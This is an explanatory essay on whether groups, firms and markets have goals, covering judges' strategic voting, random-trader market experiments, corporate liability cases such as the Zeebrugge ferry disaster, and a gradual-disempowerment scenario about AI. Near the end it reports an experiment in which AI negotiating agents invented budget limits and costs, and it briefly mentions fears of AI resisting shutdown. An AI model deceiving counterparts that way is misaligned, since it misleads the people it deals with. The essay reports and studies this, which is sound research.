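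However, the group's view on a question doesn't depend only on the members' views on that question. Imagine a second court that also votes on premises. Judge A again thinks that there was a valid contract and a breach, but B and C now both think that there was a valid contract and no breach. A still thinks the defendant is liable, and B and C still disagree. But this court rejects the claim of breach by two votes to one, so it finds the defendant not liable, the opposite of the first court's verdict.

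The judges' opinions determine the verdict but can't be worked out from it, because 16 of the 64 possible combinations of opinions lead a court that votes on premises to find the defendant liable. Which of the 16 occurred matters little to the defendant. List and Pettit compare this to the way different patterns of firing in a person's neurons can go with the same intention.

### Can explanations do without group agents?

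Supervenience leaves open whether it is worth describing the group as an agent. List's case for taking firms' goals literally rests on two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in thinking that it really has that property.

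This justification for believing in group agents is provisional, because a better theory might come along or there might be some special reason to distrust the current one. It also covers only some collectives. Firms and states are plausible cases, but treating the pedestrians on a street as an agent explains nothing. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, since the agents in these cases are still individuals. But a firm whose members quarrel bitterly over its direction can still qualify if treating it as an agent explains what it does overall.

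Pettit draws a similar boundary with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together for a purpose, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. A company, church or club has procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, and those procedures survive changes of staff. So the first premise is most plausible when we want to explain how a group would respond across many situations, not just why it did something once.

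Whether the first premise is convincing also depends on what "cannot" means. It might mean that tracking every member is too much work. This is surely true of large states, and scholars often model the Cold War as a game between two players. But then the premise describes the limits of investigators as much as the nature of states. It might instead mean that a complete account of the members would leave the group's behaviour unexplained. The discursive dilemma doesn't establish that. The judges' opinions about p and q, together with the voting rule, explain the verdict, even though their opinions about liability don't.

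A reading between these two is more defensible. "The court found the defendant liable because it accepted that there was a contract and a breach" is true of all 16 combinations of votes that lead to that verdict. An account that lists how A, B and C voted describes just one of them. That account includes every cause, but it leaves out that the verdict didn't depend on these exact votes. On this reading, talk of the court's reasons adds to the explanation without replacing the individual account.

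Roth mainly doubts the second premise. A theory justifies belief in the things it mentions only if it is better than its rivals and also good enough in absolute terms. Well-established theories in physics have no serious rivals, but theories about groups compete with theories that mention only individuals, including Jensen and Meckling's. Many people also find group minds so implausible that they would sooner reject a theory than accept that group minds exist. John Searle, for example, held that only individual brains can have intentional states. Someone who agrees with him can infer that any theory that needs group minds is mistaken or dispensable. Others can use the theory and take its talk of group minds only in the as-if sense.

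These doubts weaken List's conclusion rather than refute it, since he claims only that it is provisionally justified. The strength of that justification should depend on how well the theory performs. The profit-maximising model had a mixed record with retail chains, so it supports only modest confidence that a chain aims to maximise profit.

### Why members go along

Roth suggests that Pettit may have meant another kind of indispensability, which members discover when they try to act together. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If its members divide in the same way as the three judges, a majority will reject the cuts, and the party will have made inconsistent promises. Pettit argues that a party that tolerated this would become a laughing-stock. Any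 group with a purpose therefore has to impose some consistency on itself, however good the social science of groups is.

Roth asks whose practical problem this is. If it belongs to the party, the argument assumes the agent it was supposed to establish. If it belongs to the individual members, there is a different difficulty, which Roth illustrates with three colleagues deciding whether to take a train from the airport. They agree to take it only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails a different test, so each would reject the train. But they vote on each test separately, and each passes two to one, so the group takes it.

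Suppose A thinks the train is too slow but gets on anyway. If A is acting against A's own judgement, A is not a convincing guide to what reason requires. If A has a personal reason to go along, such as wanting the group to stick to its decisions, A's own aims explain why A boards, and Roth thinks there is then less need for a group mind.

Pettit's more recent account allows members to have reasons of their own. He says members of a group agent need only acquiesce, which means knowingly playing their part and accepting that others will play theirs. They may do so unwillingly, like a worker who takes a job to avoid starvation. This makes the individuals' behaviour less mysterious, as Roth says, but the group is still part of the explanation. A's wish to go along with the others would also have led A to take a taxi if the group had chosen one. To explain why A is on a train, we also need the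 group's judgement that the train was safe, quick and scenic enough.

Roth also sees a problem in how a group could carry out its intentions. If somebody decides on Tuesday to go for a bike ride on Saturday, the matter is settled unless something changes, such as a broken leg. But if a group relies on one member, Andre, to carry out its decision, and Andre must then decide whether to act for the group, the group hasn't settled the matter, and it is doubtful that it had an intention. Roth's solution is that a member can act directly on the group's intention without making a fresh decision. This seems to fit much of ordinary employment. A clerk usually sends out invoices without first deciding whether to share the company's aim of being paid.

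Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a related puzzle about how group agents begin. On Pettit's theory, a collection of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it seems that only an existing agent could do that. Acquiescence suggests a way out. If each person separately accepts the authority of a spokesperson or a procedure, the group can start to function without first acting as a group.

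### The judge who misreports p

So far, everyone has voted honestly. Moen (2021) argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* that List and Pettit's case fails when members vote dishonestly. In the original court, which votes on premises, suppose Judge B cares most about r and doesn't want the court to find the defendant liable. B expects honest voting to lead to a finding of liability, so B votes against p despite believing that the contract was valid.

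| | p: valid contract? | q: breach? | r: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | No (believes yes) | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Court | No | Yes | No |

The defendant goes free because of what B wanted. C could have produced the same result by misreporting q. The court's official position is now consistent, but anyone who took it literally would think that the court had doubted the contract, when two of its three judges believed in it.

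Members can also manipulate a vote on the conclusion. Suppose B believes p, C believes q, and each cares most about the court accepting that premise. If the court votes only on r and then adjusts its other views to match, both have a reason to vote for liability, because that verdict commits the court to p and q. The table lists the possibilities.

| | Everyone votes honestly | B and C care most about the verdict | B and C care most about the reasons |
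|---|---|---|---|
| Court votes on p and q | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Court votes on r | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

The rule changes the verdict only when the judges vote honestly. In the other two columns, the judges' preferences determine the verdict. List and Pettit see it as a sign that a group is in control of what it thinks when it corrects its own inconsistencies. Moen replies that the members are in control, and that the rule is only part of the environment they respond to.

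Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, adds that whoever sets the agenda may not need to lie. If B can choose what the court votes on, B can put r to the vote and leave out p and q. Moen also applies Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more mind to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. If the aims of B and the other judges explain the verdict, there is no reason to treat the court as a further agent.

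A better voting rule won't solve this. In 2007 Dietrich and List proved that, when the questions are connected, any rule that is consistent, responsive to its members and impossible to manipulate must be a dictatorship. List and Pettit hoped instead that groups could develop a culture in which members admire each other's honesty and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen objects that this works only if members know each other's real opinions, want each other's approval, and withhold that approval from people who misreport their opinions. He doubts that members would withhold it, particularly when most of them like the result.

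Misreporting can have consequences beyond a single vote. A judge who denies in one case what they affirmed in a similar case last month may lose credibility with colleagues and lawyers. Three-person examples can't show how often members decide that the gain is worth this risk, but they do show that a group's consistency is weak evidence of its independence, because members may have arranged the consistency themselves.

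Moen's second charge is that strategic voting can make a group's beliefs unresponsive to the facts. He imagines a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cuts in emissions, so they vote against that premise, and the party officially denies what all its members believe. An agent ought to form mostly true beliefs when the evidence is plain. Odd lighting can explain why Pettit's robot misjudges a bottle, but nothing in the party's surroundings explains its mistake. Moen concludes that observers have to stop treating the party as an agent and look at its members.

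People deny inconvenient facts too. Moen's example is Linda, who doesn't want to consume less and so denies that emissions cause warming. Moen says she differs from the party in that she doesn't contain smaller agents who know the truth and vote against it. The denial does come about differently, but Moen's test for agency is whether a system is predictable from the intentional stance, which ignores what is inside the system. From the outside, Linda and the party show the same pattern, since each denies a fact that would be inconvenient to admit.

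An observer might also question whether the vote expressed the party's belief. Moen sees no good reason to treat a group's official judgement as insincere. But if the party that denied global warming also moved its seaside headquarters inland to escape rising water, its behaviour would make more sense on the assumption that it believed in warming and found denying it useful.

### What remains if groups are fictions

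Moen is content for people to keep talking about what companies and parties want. He accepts that group agency can be a useful fiction, and he adopts Pettit's classification of the ways it might be useful. The fiction can save words, help with prediction, or give authority to a decision. Thomas Hobbes thought that a group could speak only through a representative, whose words then counted as the words of every member.

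Pettit rejects all three accounts. He argues that Hobbes overlooked the discursive dilemma, which would eventually lead a representative who simply announced the majority view on every question to contradict himself. Moen agrees that Hobbes missed this, but denies that the need to correct the contradictions creates a new agent. Pettit also holds that if interpreting a group as an agent successfully predicts its behavior, its agency is not fictional. Moen thinks that predictive success isn't enough when an explanation in terms of the members is more accurate.

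Even if Moen is right, talking about a group's goals is still useful in practice. He grants that a group can behave regularly enough to make commitments and function in society like any other agent. But he warns that predictions based on a group's goals are least reliable when people inside the organisation have something to gain by misleading it. Anyone who relies on these predictions should therefore find out what those people want.

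The argument from precedent loses more force, because a company whose goals are fictions is a weaker precedent. But Moen calls them fictions because a group's members, unlike a person's neurons, have aims of their own and can act strategically. That reason has nothing to do with feeling. The wheels and receptors of Pettit's bottle robot are like neurons in this respect, since none of them stands to gain by misreporting where the bottles are. Moen's objection therefore gives no reason to deny that the robot has a goal.

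## Markets, and whether they want anything

Journalists write that a firm wants profit and that "the market wants lower interest rates". But a market, unlike a company, has no procedure for deciding what to do, and in every trade the buyer wants a lower price and the seller wants a higher one.

"The market wants lower rates" is usually shorthand for saying that many people who own shares and bonds would gain from a cut in rates, because a cut tends to raise the price of what they own. The phrase leaves out savers with money in the bank and traders who have bet on a fall in prices, who would lose.

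This way of talking can affect people's decisions about money. *Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) compared stock market commentary that described price movements as deliberate actions with commentary that described them as the movements of objects, and with plain description. The first kind led investors to expect the trend to continue. That inference would be sensible if the market had a goal, but if it doesn't, the investors based their forecast on a metaphor.

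### Traders who bid at random

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of 3, 5 and 9. A trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how the two divide it. The largest possible total gain is 10, which requires the buyers at 10 and 8 to trade with the sellers at 3 and 5. Economists define a market's efficiency as the percentage of the largest possible gain that its trades achieve.

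Now suppose the traders meet at random, refuse only trades that would lose them money, and leave after one trade. When no permitted trade remains, the total gain is 10, 8 or 7. It is 8 if the buyer at 6 takes the place of the buyer at 8, and 7 if all six people trade. If every permitted pairing is equally likely at each step, the average is just under 8, so the traders achieve about 80 per cent of the possible gain without anyone aiming at it.

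Without the rule against losses, all six people would eventually trade and the total would be 7, so in this example the rule helps only a little. It matters much more if the third seller's cost is 15 instead of 9. The largest possible gain is still 10, but if everyone trades the total is 1. With the rule, that seller never trades and the total can't fall below 6.

The economists Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this idea in a more realistic auction and published the results in 1993. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the work grew out of a course he designed after the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computerised trading. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his, so he and Gode wrote one whose strategy took one line of code. It asked for a random price between its cost and 200 when selling, and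 bid a random price between 0 and its value when buying. It had no memory and did not learn. Gode and Sunder called such programs "zero-intelligence" traders.

Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the experiment. Twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, took part in a continuous double auction, in which anyone can propose a price and a trade takes place as soon as a bid meets an offer. Gode and Sunder compared programs that could not make a loss, programs that could, and graduate business students. They used five markets with different values and costs. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies, in per cent:

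| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The random traders that avoided losses did about as well as the students in four markets and better in the fifth. Sunder says he and Gode were convinced they had made a programming error. They spent months looking for it and found many bugs, but none changed the results.

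The auction's rules help explain why efficiency was so much higher than 80 per cent. Higher bids take priority over lower ones, and a buyer who values the good more can bid more. If the buyers in the example bid at random up to their values, the buyer who values the good at 10 outbids the buyer who values it at 6 seven times out of ten. Repeated bidding also raises efficiency. In the simple model Sunder describes, expected efficiency is 50 per cent if the auction ends after one round, but at least 81 per cent if bidding continues.

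Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that Gode and Sunder gave the market credit for something the traders did. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows what it is worth. To enforce the rule against trading at a loss, the organisers would have to interrogate buyers, search them and confiscate any excess cash. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule is a form of individual rationality, and that the market's efficiency depends on it.

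The rule does belong to the traders, and Sunder himself accepts that random choice within such limits is an extremely weak form of self-interest. But it is too weak to be much of a goal. One short statement about which prices a program may propose covers everything the program does, so by Bennett's test, saying that it has a goal explains nothing more. The programs also did not aim at the total gain.

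Gjerstad and Shachat also object that prices never settled with random traders. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that learned which offers others were likely to accept. So random traders can get most goods to the right people, but a stable price seems to require traders who learn.

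More skilful traders don't always make a market more efficient. In 1990 researchers entered 30 programs in a trading tournament at the Santa Fe Institute. The winner waited while the others negotiated, then took the deal when a bid and an offer were close. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, in later experiments where profitable programs multiplied, efficiency dropped once copies of the winner were in the majority.

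### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962, three decades before Gode and Sunder's paper, the economist Gary Becker used random behaviour to explain why people buy less of a good when its price rises. Economists usually derive this by assuming that shoppers get as much satisfaction as they can from their money. Becker instead considered shoppers who spend their whole budget but choose at random among the combinations of goods they can afford.

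Suppose each shopper has 60 to spend on coffee and bread. Some spend nearly everything on coffee and some almost nothing, but the average is 30. At a price of 3 they buy an average of 10 coffees, and at a price of 5 they buy 6. Peck (2006) shows that this average is identical to the demand of a textbook maximiser with a particular kind of taste, in this case one who always spends half the budget on each good. The shoppers buy less coffee because a higher price reduces what they can afford, whatever they want.

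Becker concluded that households behave "as if" they were irrational as much as they behave "as if" they were rational. In a passage quoted by Fresh Economic Thinking, he says that the main evidence for describing them as rational supports describing them as irrational equally well. Like Friedman's leaves and Alchian's lucky firms, his shoppers match predictions that assume goals they don't have.

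An observer could tell the two kinds of shopper apart by watching individuals. Someone with settled tastes will tend to buy the same basket whenever prices and income are the same, while a random shopper won't. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's random shopper as an alternative to the rational one.

Becker also wrote that households may be irrational "and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into this. The claim is true if "rational" means only that total demand falls when the price rises. Becker's model gives no reason to believe the much stronger claim that the market allocates goods efficiently. In that model, a shopper who chooses at random spends half the budget on coffee, on average, even if they hate it.

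Israel Kirzner raised a different objection in 1962. Becker's shoppers take prices as given, but somebody has to change prices for a market to reach equilibrium. As Econlib summarises the argument, at least some people in the market must be acting purposefully. Gode and Sunder's programs partly meet this objection, because their random bids set prices as well as responding to them. But those prices didn't settle, which suggests that Kirzner was partly right.

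An orderly result is therefore weak evidence that either the individuals or the market as a whole has a goal. The Israeli supermarkets' correction of their prices was better evidence.

### Two consistent shoppers with an inconsistent total

Rational individuals don't always look rational in total, even though random individuals can. An example with two shoppers shows this. Ann and Ben each have 12 to spend on apples and bread. Ann buys six apples first and spends anything left over on bread. Ben buys six loaves first and spends anything left over on apples.

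| | Apples cost 2, loaves cost 1 | Apples cost 1, loaves cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 apples | 6 apples, 3 loaves |
| Ben | 3 apples, 6 loaves | 6 loaves |
| Total | 9 apples, 6 loaves | 6 apples, 9 loaves |

Now suppose one shopper with 24 to spend had chosen these totals. When apples are expensive, the shopper buys 9 apples and 6 loaves, although 6 apples and 9 loaves would have cost only 21. When bread is expensive, the shopper buys 6 apples and 9 loaves, although 9 apples and 6 loaves would have cost only 21. The shopper seems to prefer each basket to the other, even though Ann and Ben are each consistent, as the three judges were.

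In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that very little of individual rationality carries over to a whole economy. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties survive when economists add up the demands of rational consumers:

- total demand changes smoothly as prices change, without sudden jumps;
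- the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they have to spend;
- only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Any pattern of demand with these three properties could come from an economy of rational consumers, at least as long as no price is close to zero. For example, demand for a good might rise with its price, or several different sets of prices might balance supply and demand. Economists therefore can't tell whether a market will behave like a rational person just from knowing that everyone in it is rational.

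Kirman complained that economists avoided this problem by assuming that the whole economy behaves like one "representative" consumer. He pointed out that even when such a consumer makes the same choices as the population, its preferences can be the opposite of everyone's. In an example the economist Jerison constructed in 1984, the representative prefers one situation to another, while everyone it represents prefers the second. A government that followed the representative's preferences could make everybody worse off.

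Making people more alike doesn't solve the problem. Kirman and Koch showed that consumers with identical tastes and almost identical incomes can still produce any of the awkward patterns. More recently, Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, found that a representative who shares the structure of the population's preferences can exist only if those preferences take a very restricted mathematical form.

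Real markets may still be orderly. Kirman cites work by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which tastes vary so widely that individual peculiarities cancel out and total demand is well behaved. The people in Grandmont's example have to stay within their budgets, but they don't have to maximise anything. As with Becker's shoppers, the regularity comes from the budgets, not from anybody's goal.

### Why a market has no order of priorities

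The economist Friedrich Hayek thought it was a mistake to look for a market's priorities. In a 1976 passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he reserved the word "economy" for activities that allocate resources under a single plan, according to the relative importance of different ends. He thought a household, farm or enterprise could be an economy in this sense, but the market "serves no such single order of ends". He saw what people call a national economy as a network of many such economies.

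Hayek added, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), that the market reconciles people's competing ends without ensuring that the more important ones come first. A shop may sell perfume to one customer while another goes without medicine. In the earlier example, the buyer who values the good at 10 might need it more than the one who values it at 6, or might just be richer. Sunder notes that efficiency measures the total gain, not how people share it.

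Hayek had a political reason to stress this. The Future of Freedom Foundation explains that people who think of the market as one big economy may be more willing to let a central planner run it. But his claim doesn't depend on his politics, and mathematical work by Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu gives independent grounds for doubting that a market has one set of preferences.

Hayek's distinction separates the market from the firm. Cyert and March would say that he exaggerated how consistently firms rank their aims, but a firm at least employs people to settle conflicts between its aims, while nobody has that job in a market. If Shea is right that an agent needs a consistent way to trade off its goals, a market is not an agent.

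Markets are a harder case than the pedestrians on a street whom List excludes, because many markets have elaborate rules. But those rules determine how people may trade, not what the market should do next. The company that runs a stock exchange, by contrast, may well want more trading.

"The market expects a rate cut" is easier to defend than "the market wants a rate cut". A bond's price reflects information from many traders and can be more accurate than their individual reasoning. Sunder reports that he and Karim Jamal simulated markets in which traders relied on biased rules of thumb, and that these markets still reached the prices ideally rational traders would have produced. Such a price works a little like a belief that none of the traders formed. But a market has nothing that plays the role of List's motivational states. If the central bank raises rates, bond prices fall, whereas a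 property company that wanted lower rates might lobby the government, refinance its loans or delay a project until rates came down.

### Power without a goal

Markets can force governments to reverse policies even if markets want nothing. In the autumn of 2022, investors sold British government bonds after ministers announced large tax cuts without saying how they would pay for them. Within weeks the government had reversed most of the cuts. Each investor only had to want to avoid a loss for this to happen, though it looked as though the market had vetoed the policy.

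Some writers class markets with AI because of this impersonal power. Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* quotes a June 2023 essay in *The Economist* by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. People in the technology industry had been comparing language models to the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that began as an artificial servant and rebelled. Farrell and Shalizi replied that markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy are shoggoths we have lived among for centuries. They described markets and bureaucracies as vast, impersonal systems that turn people's scattered knowledge into useful simplifications.

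The economic historian Brad DeLong made the same comparison in 2025 in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*. He called markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems and described Adam Smith's invisible hand as a computational device. In his view, their size and impersonality make these systems powerful but also opaque and unaccountable, and they can terrify people caught up in them.

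Hayek could have accepted much of this, since a system can process information without ranking anyone's ends. An auction that reliably increases the total gain might count as an optimisation process, a term the essayist Scott Alexander applies to corporations. But the comparison is about information and power, so it gives little guidance on whether an AI system has goals. A particular AI system might have a kind of stable plan that no market has.

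A reader named Seth wrote in a comment at Language Log that another difference is that markets and bureaucracies would cease to exist if humanity did, whereas people who fear AI imagine something that could exist without us. Markets do depend on humanity now, because people do most of the work and buy most of what it produces.

### A harm that nobody wants

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could take over these roles, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, as well as some of the influence they exercise deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy.

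A company may replace its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. Its former employees then have less money to spend, so other companies give less weight to what they want. The government collects more of its revenue from highly automated companies and less from wages, so it has more reason to please those companies and less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy. The companies can use their influence to win rules that favour further automation. After enough rounds of this, most people might have little say over how their country uses its land, energy and money, and no practical way to regain it.

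Nobody has to want that outcome. The company wants to stay in business, the government wants revenue, and each AI system might do exactly what its operator asked. So the argument doesn't depend on whether a computer can want anything. That question would matter more to a warning that a particular system will resist shutdown because it wants to keep running.

The scenario has other weak points. It requires AI to replace people in most kinds of work, including jobs that don't exist yet. It also requires voters to lose their influence without first using it to tax the companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues think such a correction could become harder with time, because economic power shapes politics and culture. To find out whether that was happening, an investigator would track the share of national income that goes to wages and the sources of government revenue, since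 searching the AI systems for hidden goals would not settle the question.

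## How courts attribute knowledge and intention to a company

Companies and markets can both do harm that nobody wanted, but the victims can take a company to court. Many laws make guilt depend on what the defendant knew or intended, so judges and legislators have had to decide what it means for a company to know or intend something. They have adopted several rules, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts.

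### A ferry that sailed with its doors open

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. According to The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*, it was carrying 459 passengers and 80 crew. Water flooded the car deck as the ship gathered speed, and it capsized just outside the harbour. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193.

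The assistant bosun, who should have closed the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was responsible for making sure somebody closed them, but he went to the bridge without seeing it done. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light for them. He followed the usual practice of assuming the ship was ready unless someone reported a problem.

Managers on shore had passed up several chances to prevent this. Some of the company's captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers had treated the idea as a joke. The Independent (2017) recounts three warnings to the owners about open doors. The owners replied to one that nobody had worried about it before, to another that it wasn't their business to tell crews how to do their jobs, and to the last that they were busy. Within days of the disaster, the company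 fitted lights to the Herald's sister ships.

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, blamed the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun. He also blamed the company, which he found infected from top to bottom with "the disease of sloppiness", a phrase that List quotes. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* reported at the time that he held the management at fault.

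### Why the manslaughter case failed

Prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals with manslaughter. The trial judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, which had been in doubt. But under English law the company could be guilty only if a particular person, senior enough to count as its "directing mind", was personally guilty.

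Few employees were senior enough to be treated as the company's mind. In 1971 the House of Lords considered a case in which a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price after running out of the cheap packets. Tesco blamed the shop's manager, and the Lords agreed that his mistake was not Tesco's, because he was too junior.

In the ferry case, the prosecution couldn't prove that any one senior person had been reckless about an obvious and serious risk of a ship sailing with its doors open. It also couldn't combine several people's lesser failings into one guilty mind. In 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two.

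This rule favoured large companies, because their responsibility for safety is usually divided among many people. The first English company convicted of manslaughter, in 1994, was a small firm that ran an activity centre. Four teenagers had drowned on one of its canoe trips. The jury also convicted its managing director, who had run the business closely enough to be its directing mind.

Parliament replaced the rule for deaths of this kind with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation now commits an offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected, in breach of a duty of care to the person who died. Senior management's role must be a substantial element of the failure, but no individual manager has to be guilty of anything. Jurors may also consider whether attitudes or accepted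 practices in the organisation encouraged the failure, and could use evidence such as the captains' requests for a light and the jokes about them.

### Adding up what employees know

American federal courts use a broader rule. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1909, a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee, however junior, commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The rule is still hard to apply when no single employee knows enough to be guilty.

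*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) dealt with knowledge divided among employees. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports at the time. Suppose the teller knew about the withdrawals but thought the rule applied to each cheque separately, while a colleague in another department understood the rule but had never heard of the customer. Neither would know that the bank had to file a report.

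The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, and the appeals court approved that instruction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge into compartments, and that this division shouldn't let them escape liability.

The crime also required the bank to have broken the rule wilfully. To find that intention, the court relied partly on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report, and did not add together employees' innocent intentions. Other courts have been wary even of pooling knowledge. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to use pooled knowledge to show that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims, because a plaintiff could then prove a company's guilt by combining pieces of information that different employees held innocently.

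### Whose knowledge counts

A third approach comes from the Privy Council in London, which was then New Zealand's highest court of appeal. In 1990 two investment managers at Meridian, a fund management company, used money under its control to buy 49 per cent of a listed New Zealand company. The law required anyone holding at least 5 per cent of such a company to disclose the holding promptly once they knew, or ought to have known, about it. Meridian's board knew nothing about the purchase, so Meridian argued that as a company it hadn't known either.

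In the 1995 decision, Lord Hoffmann determined whose knowledge counted by looking at the purpose of the disclosure law, which was to tell the market quickly who was buying large stakes. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could keep its purchases secret as long as its board avoided learning about them. He therefore treated the knowledge of the managers who bought the shares as Meridian's knowledge. He added that the answer might be different under another law. For example, a company would not necessarily be guilty of manslaughter if its lorry driver killed someone by driving recklessly.

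The four rules differ in how much they require of any one person.

| Rule | What the court looks for | Must one person have the relevant state of mind? |
|---|---|---|
| English manslaughter law in 1990 | A guilty senior person | Yes |
| *Bank of New England* | Facts that employees knew between them | Not for knowledge |
| *Meridian* | The knowledge of whoever the law's purpose picks out | Yes, but not necessarily a director |
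| The 2007 Act | A gross failure of management | No |

None of these ways of attributing knowledge or intention to a company depends on whether the company feels anything. Proof that P&O could not feel fear or remorse would not have changed the verdict.

Some of these rules support the argument from precedent better than others. Under the old manslaughter rule and *Meridian*, "the company knew" is close to shorthand for "this person knew", and that person has feelings. *Bank of New England* is a better precedent because the bank could know something that no employee knew, much as the three-judge court could reach a verdict that most of its members rejected.

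A court may attribute knowledge to a bank only to encourage banks to organise their information better. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay describe the pooling of employees' knowledge as an explicit legal fiction, which courts justify by the need to hold powerful organisations accountable. Hoffmann went further and denied that "the company as such" exists apart from the rules for attributing acts to it. His view is hard to reconcile with group-agent realism, the view that some organisations literally have beliefs and goals. The legal cases are therefore good evidence that people can usefully attribute knowledge to a thing that feels nothing, but weak evidence that the thing literally has it.

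### When the blame doesn't add up

After the ferry trial, it seemed to many people that the blame the law had assigned fell far short of what 193 deaths called for. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. List adapts a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap occurs when three conditions hold:

- a "merely minimal agent" does something, meaning an entity that can act but that people don't treat as responsible for its actions;
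- nobody else is fully responsible for what it did;
- a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

The ferry company can be blamed for the deaths if we assume that it was an agent and that its staff did not bear all the blame. A person who had run a ferry alone and ignored repeated warnings about its doors would clearly have been to blame for such deaths.

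List would close the gap in responsibility by holding the company itself responsible and penalising it through its assets or its licence to operate. The people involved would remain responsible for what they did in carrying out, authorising or designing its activities, but List sees no reason to expect their shares always to add up to full responsibility for the harm. He objects to accepting the gap as regrettable, as people do after a storm, because a company's harm comes from the actions of an agent, while a storm's damage doesn't come from anybody's intentional actions.

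List admits that wanting to close a gap in responsibility doesn't show that there is somebody to blame. People may bear little responsibility for the damage a hurricane does, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. He therefore counts an entity as responsible only if it can judge right from wrong and act on its judgements, has the information it needs to make them, and controls what it does. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can give them reasons to change course. The ferry company fitted the lights quickly after the disaster, which suggests that it could have responded to its captains' reasons earlier.

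These conditions don't mention feelings either, although some philosophers think nothing can deserve blame without them. They do exclude anything that can't judge right from wrong. An animal can pursue goals without that ability, and List thinks the same was true of the AI systems he knew of.

Responsibility gaps can still arise with AI. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines can't be responsible for behaviour they are in principle unable to predict. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, since a maker can choose not to release an unpredictable machine. But he thinks an AI system could do serious harm even if its designers, owners and operators had all been careful. He compares these people to parents, who help shape their children but aren't usually held responsible for crimes the children commit as adults.

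List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or human representatives accept full responsibility for them. He also gives the option of strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they did nothing wrong. Like the 2007 Act, this option avoids the question of what anyone knew or intended.

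### Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

Suppose a firm tells an AI system to negotiate the best price it can, and the system lies about the firm's budget. Nobody at the firm intended the lie, but calling it an accident seems wrong.

Gervais and Nay produced lies of this kind in an experiment. They had two AI agents negotiate a software licence without a script, and told one to keep the cost down and the other to raise as much revenue as possible. The agents reached a deal in all 100 sessions, and they consistently used tactics such as inventing budget limits and costs that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

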